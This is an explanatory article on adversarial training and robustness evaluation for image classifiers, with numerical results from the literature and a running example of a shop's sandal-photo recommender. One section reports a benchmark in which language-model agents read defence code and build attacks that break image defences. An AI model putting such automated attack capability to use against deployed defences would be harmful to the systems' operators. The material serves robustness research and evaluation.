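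An ordinary step on the clean image would also have protected this label. But it would have reduced the sum of the absolute weights, which limits how far an attacker can move z, from 5 to only 4.95, compared with 4.90 for the adversarial step.

On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network with layers ten times the usual width. Ordinary training gave it a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this result "still far from satisfactory".

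Their transfer tests suggest that the gain was not gradient masking. The network kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack using its own gradients, 64.2% on perturbed pictures transferred from a separately trained copy of the defended network, and 86.0% on those transferred from an undefended network. The direct attack did the most damage, whereas masking would have made it weaker than the transferred attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) cite similar evidence from attacks that use no gradients, which are weaker than PGD against adversarially trained networks but stronger than PGD against networks that mask their gradients.

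### The earlier one-step version

Adversarial training began with a much cheaper attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, perturbed each picture with a single FGSM step and trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed losses:

α·L(x, y) + (1 − α)·L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave the losses on clean and adversarial images equal weight (α = 0.5). On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on digits altered by FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference, because such noise rarely shifts an image in the direction an attacker would choose. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise changed every pixel by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it changed each pixel by a random amount up to ε.

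One FGSM step solves the inner problem exactly for a linear model with two classes, but in a deep network it can miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable substitute for PGD.

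Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Fast is better than free* (2020) revived one-step training by starting each attack from a random point in the perturbation budget, which cut training time to about six minutes on CIFAR10 and 12 hours on ImageNet. Researchers still study the failure, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to test whether newer fast methods avoid it.

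### Free adversarial training

An attack with K steps needs K passes forward and backward through the network, and updating the weights needs another. PGD training therefore costs roughly K + 1 times as much as ordinary training, or about eight times for K = 7. Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this extra cost by using each backward pass twice. The same pass can produce the gradient for the weights, g_θ, and the gradient for the pixels, g_x. With a learning rate τ, each pass updates both the network and the perturbation:

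θ ← θ − τ·g_θ

δ ← Clip[ δ + ε·sign(g_x) ]

Updating the perturbation δ only once per picture would be a one-step attack, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row to let δ build up. It also divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 8, for example, it makes 10 passes instead of 80. Each new batch starts with the δ left over from the previous one, even though that δ was computed for different pictures.

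These are some of Shafahi and colleagues' results on CIFAR10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training with m = 8 repeats matched PGD training in about one seventh of the time. Both accuracies were lower at m = 10 than at m = 8.

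Free training compares less favourably with PGD training on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, a ResNet50 trained with m = 4 for about 50 hours on four GPUs reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under a 100-step PGD attack. Two-step PGD training took about three and a half times as long and scored about four points higher on both measures, at 64.1% and 36.3%. Free training is still used because many research groups have the computing resources for it, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust networks this way.

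### TRADES: accuracy and stability as separate terms

The min-max objective mixes two kinds of failure. A network may misclassify a picture before anyone alters it, or it may classify the clean picture correctly but change its answer under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

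The natural error is the share of clean pictures that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a perturbation within the budget can push across a decision boundary.

An artificial example shows how far clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns every stripe has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each. In real photographs, a small perturbation does not turn a sandal into a running shoe, so the example proves only that a conflict is possible.

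The training method that follows from this split is called TRADES. Its loss for a picture x is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output and x′ is any picture within the budget around x. The term with the label y rewards accuracy on clean pictures. The other term compares the outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures, rewarding stability whether or not the label is right. The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts. At x′ = x the outputs are identical and the gradient of their difference is zero, so the search for x′ must start from a slightly noisy copy of the picture.

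On CIFAR10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it again to 5 added only six points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell much less over the same range, from 99.41% to 99.16%.

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack. In the same comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.30% and 47.04%. Subtracting the natural error from the robust error gives the boundary error, which is the share of all images that were classified correctly when clean but misclassified under attack. It was about 28% for TRADES and 40% for the older method.

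The stability term needs no labels, so a defender can also use unlabelled pictures for training. An online shop might train on its own product photos, even if nobody has sorted them into the classifier's categories.

### Measured robustness is not a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can move the output by more than a stated amount. Adversarial training provides no such proof, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly and may find a perturbation whose loss is below the true maximum. An attack that changes a picture's label proves that the picture is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure for those test pictures.

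Stronger attacks often lower an adversarially trained network's measured accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% accurate against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reduces the problem by testing every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence. One such attack reversed the apparent gain from MeanSparse, an operator added to an already adversarially trained CIFAR10 network. The original network scored 73.71%. With the operator, it scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but only 73.10% against the adaptive attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the higher figure to name MeanSparse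 the most robust CIFAR10 model.

Robustness can be proved, but for fewer pictures. Shafahi and colleagues compare their results with randomized smoothing, which certifies predictions by averaging them over many noisy copies of a picture. It certified about 12% of ImageNet pictures within an L2 distance of 3, which they treat as roughly equivalent to an L∞ budget of 2/255. Their own network had a measured robust accuracy of 43% at 2/255. The certificate also covers perturbations that the L∞ budget does not allow, so the gap between 12% and 43% overstates how much robust accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

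### Robust overfitting, more data and larger models

An adversarially trained network can keep improving on perturbed training pictures while getting worse on perturbed pictures it has never seen, which is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adapts to a weak attack, robust overfitting can happen even with strong PGD attacks, because the network adapts to the particular training pictures. Clean accuracy may not reveal this, so a defender has to measure robust accuracy on separate pictures during training and keep the weights that scored highest.

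Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a version of this remedy. They used their network's error on adversarial digits to decide when to stop training, because its error on clean validation digits had levelled off and the adversarial error had not.

Adding training data addresses the cause more directly, because a larger training set is harder to memorise. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the network at the top of RobustBench used another 300 million synthetic ones. In an older copy of the leaderboard, reproduced in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, the best entry from 2023 used 50 million synthetic pictures and had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Using six times as many synthetic pictures and a larger network has since raised that accuracy by less than three percentage points.

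Model size matters because a robust classifier must give the same answer throughout a region around each picture, which may require a more complicated boundary between classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Shafahi and colleagues saw a milder effect on ImageNet at 4/255. Moving from a ResNet50 to a ResNet152 raised clean accuracy from 60.2% to 64.4% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 36.0%, but training took 2.4 times as long.

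Most of the improvement since 2017 therefore required much more computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 for a small network, PreactResNet-18, with PGD training. That is close to what Mądry and colleagues measured, although AutoAttack is a harder test than their PGD attack.

### Current scores and the loss of clean accuracy

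In April 2026, RobustBench's leading CIFAR10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against perturbations of up to 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Under attacks within that limit, the best available network therefore misclassifies at least a quarter of the test pictures, including the 6% it gets wrong without any attack.

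ImageNet is closer to product photography than CIFAR10 is, because its pictures are larger and cover 1,000 classes. Bunzel collected 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench. Their average clean accuracy was 73.1%, and their average robust accuracy at 4/255 was 46.7%. The ten most robust averaged 77.9% clean accuracy. None of the 30 exceeded 81.5% on clean pictures, while the best undefended network reached 91.0%. The ImageNet budget is half the usual CIFAR10 budget, so robust accuracies for the two datasets are not directly comparable.

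Part of the accuracy gap between the robust networks and the best undefended network comes from differences in design and training data, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. In these comparisons, the robust networks lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR10 average is less reliable because more than half of its comparisons used only a similar architecture. The ImageNet comparisons all used the same architecture, but some used undefended networks trained with an older recipe, so the loss against a modern alternative may be larger. Results also varied greatly between networks, from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

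### Adversarial robustness distillation

A shop that cannot afford to run a very large network for every photo might want to pass its robustness on to a smaller one. In adversarial robustness distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities of a teacher that has already gone through adversarial training. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, write the basic loss as

(1 − α)·CE(S(x), y) + α·τ²·KL(S(x′), P(x))

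S is the student, P is the teacher, and x′ is an image perturbed to attack the student. CE is the usual classification loss on the clean image. KL measures how much the student's probabilities for the perturbed image differ from the teacher's probabilities for the clean one. The weight α balances the two losses, and τ is the distillation temperature. The KL term resembles the stability term in TRADES, except that the student has to match the teacher's output on the clean image instead of its own.

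Defensive distillation also uses soft labels and a temperature, but it trains both of its networks only on unperturbed pictures. In robustness distillation, the teacher was trained on attacked pictures, and the loss above trains the student on them too. This trains the student to keep its output stable under attack, which changing the temperature alone does not do.

The measured benefit is modest. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scored 81.33% on clean pictures and 46.63% against AutoAttack. An earlier form of robustness distillation scored 84.01% and 45.78%, and Zou and colleagues' version scored 83.56% and 47.75%. Distillation recovered two or three points of clean accuracy with little change in robustness. Zou and colleagues claim to eliminate the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but their network was still about ten points less accurate on clean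 pictures than the same network without any defence, which scored 93.49%. Their gain of 1.1 points in robust accuracy is also only about twice the standard deviation between training runs, which was about half a point for a similar network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*.

Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, train the student on clean pictures only. Several adversarially trained teachers supply the soft labels, and the method gives more weight to the teachers that predict best on each picture. The student therefore takes less computation to train, although training the teachers still adds to the total. Ullah and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing,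 so its value for large colour photos remains uncertain.

They also call their method "defensive distillation", although the original had no adversarially trained teacher. The original method still appears in surveys of defences. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) repeats its inventors' figures, and the entry doesn't mention that Carlini and Wagner had broken it. A shop considering a "distilled" extractor would need to find out whether the teacher was adversarially trained and which attacks the student has been tested against.

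## How do attacks get past adversarial training?

Attacks succeed against adversarially trained networks for three reasons. Sometimes the network was never robust, because the attack used in training was too weak and testing did not reveal the problem. Even a network that withstands attacks on most pictures fails on others when the changes are within the perturbation budget, and better attacks find more of these failures. An attacker may also make a change that the training did not cover, such as a larger perturbation or a rotation. A defender can fix the first problem by training with a stronger attack, but nobody has eliminated the errors within the budget for colour photographs, and a seller has no reason to stay within it.

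### One-step training can weaken the attack instead of resisting it

Training with FGSM lowers the loss only at the picture that a single FGSM step produces. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2017) shows that this objective has at least two very different perfect solutions: a network with no harmful pictures nearby, and a network whose gradients lead FGSM to harmless pictures while harmful ones remain within reach. In the paper's experiments, one-step attacks on the trained networks produced pictures that even undefended networks classified easily, which pointed to the second solution, known as gradient masking.

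Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes perturbed pictures on other, already trained networks. Spoiling its own gradients no longer lowers the new network's loss, because the perturbations don't depend on them. But the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the defence is still vulnerable to R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before the FGSM step and so computes the gradient slightly away from the original picture. The review also reports that R+FGSM was more effective than a two-step attack against networks with standard adversarial training. A random step uses no information about the network, so its success suggests that the gradient at the original picture was misleading.

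*Fast is better than free* shows that the robustness a network gains from one-step adversarial training depends heavily on where the attack starts and how far it steps. All four networks below were trained on CIFAR10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested against 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
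|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The two networks with no robustness have normal clean accuracy, so a shop that checked only ordinary photos would not notice the problem.

*Fast is better than free* attributes these failures to a lack of variety in the training pictures. Starting from the original picture, FGSM changes nearly every colour value by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes. A random start followed by a step of 2ε has the same effect, because the step moves every value to the edge of the budget or past it, and clipping returns it to the edge. With a step of 1.25ε, about three eighths of the values stop short of the edge.

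This is the catastrophic overfitting described earlier, and it happens abruptly. In a CIFAR10 run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose. Testing only with FGSM would have made the model seem more robust.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that the rise occurs because a one-step perturbation carries information about the network that produced it, which the network can learn to recognise instead of the object in the picture. They found that the internal channels responding to the perturbation became dominant and suppressed those responding to the picture. They also produced the failure in multi-step training, so using several steps does not rule it out.

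A simple remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on a few training pictures and stop training when it falls. This raised the robust accuracy of the network in the table's first row from zero to 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%. Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences between gradients at nearby points. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) criticises such methods because they can take as long as multi-step training, which removes the speed advantage of using one step.

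One-step training can still give real robustness. *Fast is better than free* used an exact solver to measure how many MNIST digits a small network would classify correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.1. The solver verified 96.8% for a network trained with randomly started FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy under a PGD attack was 97.53%, so the attack overestimated its robustness by less than a percentage point. The solver was too slow to check perturbations of up to 0.3 or to check larger networks.

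### AutoAttack and the errors within the budget

PGD can also miss adversarial images when a network has been trained properly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size and the classification loss as common causes. They built AutoAttack to correct both, so that researchers could test different defences without adjusting the attack by hand.

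Its first component, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. It also halves the step size if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. This lets it search the budget broadly before refining the result. Ordinary PGD often levelled off at a lower loss, even after 1,000 steps, so running an attack for many steps does not show that it has found the worst picture.

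The gradient of the ordinary classification loss nearly vanishes when the logits are large, as it did after defensive distillation. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that compares logits and divides by their spread:

DLR = −(z_y − max{z_i : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If three classes have logits of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5.

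AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, aiming for any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the network's scores but no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Because different attacks succeed on different pictures, accuracy under all four can be lower than under the strongest single attack. One defence by Xiao and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, which FAB did not lower at all. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy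 more than any of the three gradient-based attacks, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, and AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 48. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. These are some of the CIFAR10 results, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, which is almost the same:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
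|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| One-step training, random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |

The first four lost three to five points, so their published figures were somewhat too high but broadly correct. Wang and Zhang's network lost 40 points. Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 69.62% with the ordinary loss, but at 29.73% with the targeted DLR loss. The network had looked far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network but was actually less robust.

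The choice of loss mattered more than the step size across the 43 networks trained for the L∞ norm. The best version of ordinary PGD with the classification loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered the average only to 54.00% with the same loss, but to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss.

AutoAttack's estimate can be close to a network's true robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network so that its robustness could be proved, and the proof covered at least 93.32% of the test digits. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point gap. Ordinary adversarially trained networks for colour photographs have no proven lower limit so close to the measured value.

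Robust accuracy is also an average over pictures, while an attacker can choose which picture to use and needs only one that works. Suppose a network withstands an attack on 74% of pictures, about the current record on CIFAR10, and a seller has five photos of the same sandal. If the outcomes were independent, the network would withstand the attack on all five only 22% of the time, though outcomes for photos of one product are probably not independent.

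### What an adaptive evaluation requires

AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every defence, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker finds out which part of a particular defence stops the standard attacks and changes the attack to get around that part.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner established much of this method in 2018, when they broke a series of published defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that give an attacker no useful direction. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) repeats their division of these gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding ones. Each has a different remedy:

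- A shattered gradient comes from a step with no useful derivative, such as converting each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- A stochastic gradient comes from a random element in the defence. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
- A vanishing gradient becomes too small to use, and an exploding one too large. The attacker can rescale the logits or choose another loss, as Carlini and Wagner did against defensive distillation.

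Athalye and colleagues found that PGD adversarial training held up better than most of the defences they tested. It does not depend on hiding gradients, so techniques for getting around hidden gradients help an attacker little. Two years later, Croce and Hein still counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and the most robust networks in their tests used variations of it.

Adding another defence to adversarial training can make a network look more robust than it is. Yang and colleagues combined adversarial training with matrix estimation, a randomised method of reconstructing each picture before classification, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.8%. Croce and Hein lowered this to 26.3% by averaging the gradient over 20 runs at every step of their attack. That is well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which had no added defence, although the two networks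 also differ in other ways.

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences with adaptive attacks in 2020. They advised attackers to study a defence's code, because its paper may describe it imperfectly. A checklist for evaluating defences, published a year earlier, calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that each attack has converged, meaning that more computation would not improve it. Croce and Hein found that even papers trying to follow these guidelines could overestimate robustness.

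*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to automate more of the work by searching for better combinations of AutoAttack's components. The original set is still in common use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 images for each network. But the original set can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack finds, as it did with MeanSparse.

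### Language-model agents that attack defences

Most of the effort in an adaptive attack goes into understanding someone else's code, which language models can now partly do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 come from public research code and 24 from a self-study course that presents real defences in simplified code. An agent receives the code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget, and must return altered pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

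The agents work in four steps, much as a human attacker would. They run the defence on a picture, make the computation differentiable, try one FGSM step, and extend it to PGD. In the early version of the study, the best agent on research code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In one failed attempt, an agent bypassed a non-differentiable part by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which was unrelated to the defence.

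Outdated software also protected some defences. The agents broke none of the 16 that used the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions it did not have. Giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not significantly help.

The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025), has the latest published scores:

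| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores are more than a year old, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so current agents would probably break more defences. In the early version, an attack already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

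The scores provide little information about adversarial training in particular. Carlini and colleagues kept only a few of its dozens of variants, because an attack that works on one would probably work on the others. The threshold for success, half of a network's clean accuracy, also separates very similar networks. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy, just above its threshold, and would count as unbroken, while the network with free training keeps 41.47%, just below its threshold, and would count as broken.

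Breaking an image defence does not always take a sophisticated agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, observes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little computation, break image defences far more effectively than people can by hand.

### Changes that the training did not cover

Even a perfect score within the budget would not show that a model resists larger perturbations. After its adversarial training step, the two-pixel model from the previous section gave the sandal image an output of −0.41. An attacker with ε = 0.05 could raise that output by only 0.245, but one with ε = 0.1 could raise it by 0.49, to 0.08, and change the label to "running shoe".

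Real networks can lose most of their robustness over a similar range. Croce and Hein tested JEM-10, a classifier that did not use adversarial training, on CIFAR10. Its accuracy was 47.97% at a budget of 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks may decline more slowly beyond their budget, but their training objective includes no perturbation larger than ε. Training for a larger budget also reduces clean accuracy. With the one-step method of *Fast is better than free*, doubling the budget on ImageNet from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean accuracy from 60.90% to 55.45%, and the network withstood PGD at the new budget on only 30.18% of pictures.

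A limit set in another norm also allows different changes. Under the common L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR10, an attacker may change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255, as the L∞ limit allows, exceeds the L2 limit more than threefold.

Training against one norm can even make a network weaker under the other. In a linear model, an L∞ attacker can move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an L2 attacker by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Compare a model that gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.01 each with one that gives a single pixel a weight of 0.5:

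| Model | Largest L∞ effect | Largest L2 effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.01 | 1.0 × ε | 0.1 × ε |
| One weight of 0.5 | 0.5 × ε | 0.5 × ε |

If both models classify clean pictures equally well, L∞ training favours the single-weight model, because an L∞ attack has half the effect on it. But an L2 attack is five times as effective against that model. Deep networks do not necessarily behave this way, and robustness to one norm may partly carry over to the other.

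Croce and Hein tested each network only in the norm it had trained for, so their results don't show how much robustness carries over to other norms. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR10 networks kept 49.25% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 69.24% at an L2 budget of 0.5, but these were two separate networks facing different attacks. A defender can include several norms at once in the min-max objective, and *Fast is better than free* cites two such extensions from 2019, by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini and colleagues. This gives the attacker more options in every training step, which makes the network's task harder.

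Many ordinary edits exceed these budgets without looking suspicious. Brightening a photo by a tenth of the full range changes most colour values by about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR10 budget. Rotating a sandal slightly, or moving it one pixel to the side, can change values along its outline from a dark 0.2 to a white 1.0, a difference of 204/255, but a shopper would see the same sandal. Adversarial training at 8/255 does not include any of these pictures.

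A patch goes further by changing a small area as much as the attacker likes. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 photo, and every value inside it can be anything from 0 to 255. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list 24 physical attacks on image classifiers, including seven that use patches and five that use light. Others use stickers, printed images, the camera or its viewing position. They conclude that no single defence can deal with every kind of attack.

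Sellers have even more freedom, because they decide what the photo shows. They can photograph the sandal on a running track, add a running shoe beside it, or upload a different picture. No perturbation budget covers these changes, and different features may be correct for the new photo.

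## Does a robust classifier also have robust features?

A robust classifier's features are also robust to some extent, although its training does not require this. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep a picture's label the same under attack. A recommender uses the whole feature vector, which can change a lot without changing the label. In experiments, much of a network's robustness has carried over to new classifiers built on its features, at least when the new pictures resembled the old ones. Some newer methods train the features themselves to change little under attack, which is closer to what a recommender needs.

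### A change that leaves the label alone

Suppose a feature vector has two entries, φ₁ for how enclosed a shoe is and φ₂ for how colourful it is. The head subtracts the logit for "sandal" from the logit for "running shoe" to get z = φ₁ − 2, and outputs "running shoe" when z is above zero. φ₂ has a weight of zero because colour does not separate the two classes. An attacker alters the photo of a plain sandal so that φ₂ rises from 1 to 5. The shop also sells another sandal, with features (1, 0), and a running shoe, with features (3, 5).

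| Photo | φ | z | Label | Distance to other sandal | Distance to running shoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | −1 | sandal | 1 | 4.5 |
| Altered | (1, 5) | −1 | sandal | 5 | 2 |

A search for similar products would now return the running shoe before the other sandal. The logits, and therefore the classification loss, have not changed. Adversarial training uses perturbations that raise this loss, so it would not correct this change in ranking.

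Robust accuracy rules out some feature attacks. An attacker who gave the sandal exactly the features of a running shoe would also give it the running shoe's label, so if no permitted change can alter the label, the attacker cannot perfectly imitate a product in another class. Partial imitation, as in the table, is still possible, and so is imitation within the class. The seller of an unpopular sandal could copy the features of a best-selling one, and "sandal" would still be the correct label.

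A real classifier head also ignores many directions in feature space. How far an attacker can push the features along those directions depends on the layers before the head. These layers compute all the features together, so training that stabilises the features the head uses may stabilise the others too.

### Copying another picture's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how far an attacker can move the features of an undefended network. They took a source picture x and an unrelated guide picture x_g, and looked for the altered picture x′ that solves

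minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

The objective does not include a class label. In most of the experiments, φ was the 4,096 features just before the head of CaffeNet, an early image network. With a budget of 5/255, the distance between the altered picture and the guide fell to an average of 32% of its original value, and with 10/255 it fell to 12%. At 10/255, the network also gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of 100 random pairs.

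Sabour and colleagues compared these movements with the distances between real pictures. Only 8% of the altered pictures stayed closer to their source than the average distance between two pictures of the source's class. The altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs, and in 72% to 91% of pairs on five other networks. A nearest-neighbour image search would treat such a pair almost alike.

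The altered pictures also had ordinary-looking features. In statistical tests, they fell among the guide's natural neighbours, whereas pictures altered only to change the label tended to lie apart from real ones. A filter for unusual feature vectors would therefore probably miss a feature attack. Adversarial training may not protect against it either, because it uses pictures made by label attacks.

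Attacks that change a picture's label also move its features, though less precisely. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that many adversarial pictures had features far from those of real pictures in their original class, and that most had moved closer to the target class. This supports the seller's guess that a picture given a new label will also have features similar to those of pictures in that class.

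Training on photographs does not seem to cause the weakness. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's trained weights with random orthonormal ones, the attack again left only 12% of the distance to the guide's features at 10/255. They suspect that the network's structure is partly responsible. However, on a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the attack often stopped before the features came close to the guide's. A shop's own fine-tuned extractor may therefore respond differently from a public one.

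An attacker who does not know the extractor has a harder task. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the pictures that Sabour and colleagues made for one network, but they usually did not assign them the guide's class. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, designed a targeted feature attack to transfer between networks. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe a later attack that matched features on public copies of CLIP, a network that gives pictures and texts comparable feature vectors. Other large models often responded to the resulting pictures as the attacker intended.

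### How much robustness carries over to a new task

If adversarial training stabilised only the feature directions that the original classifier head uses, a new head for other classes would get little protection. Researchers can test this by freezing a robust extractor and training a new head on unaltered pictures.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two ResNet50 extractors, one trained normally on ImageNet and the other with free adversarial training. The new tasks were CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the latter a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 5/255.

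| Extractor | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR10 | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| Robust | CIFAR10 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR100 | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| Robust | CIFAR100 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The robust network had scored about 27% under the same attack on ImageNet, so the new CIFAR10 classifier kept most of that robustness. A ResNet50 adversarially trained on CIFAR10 itself scored much higher, at 53.11%.

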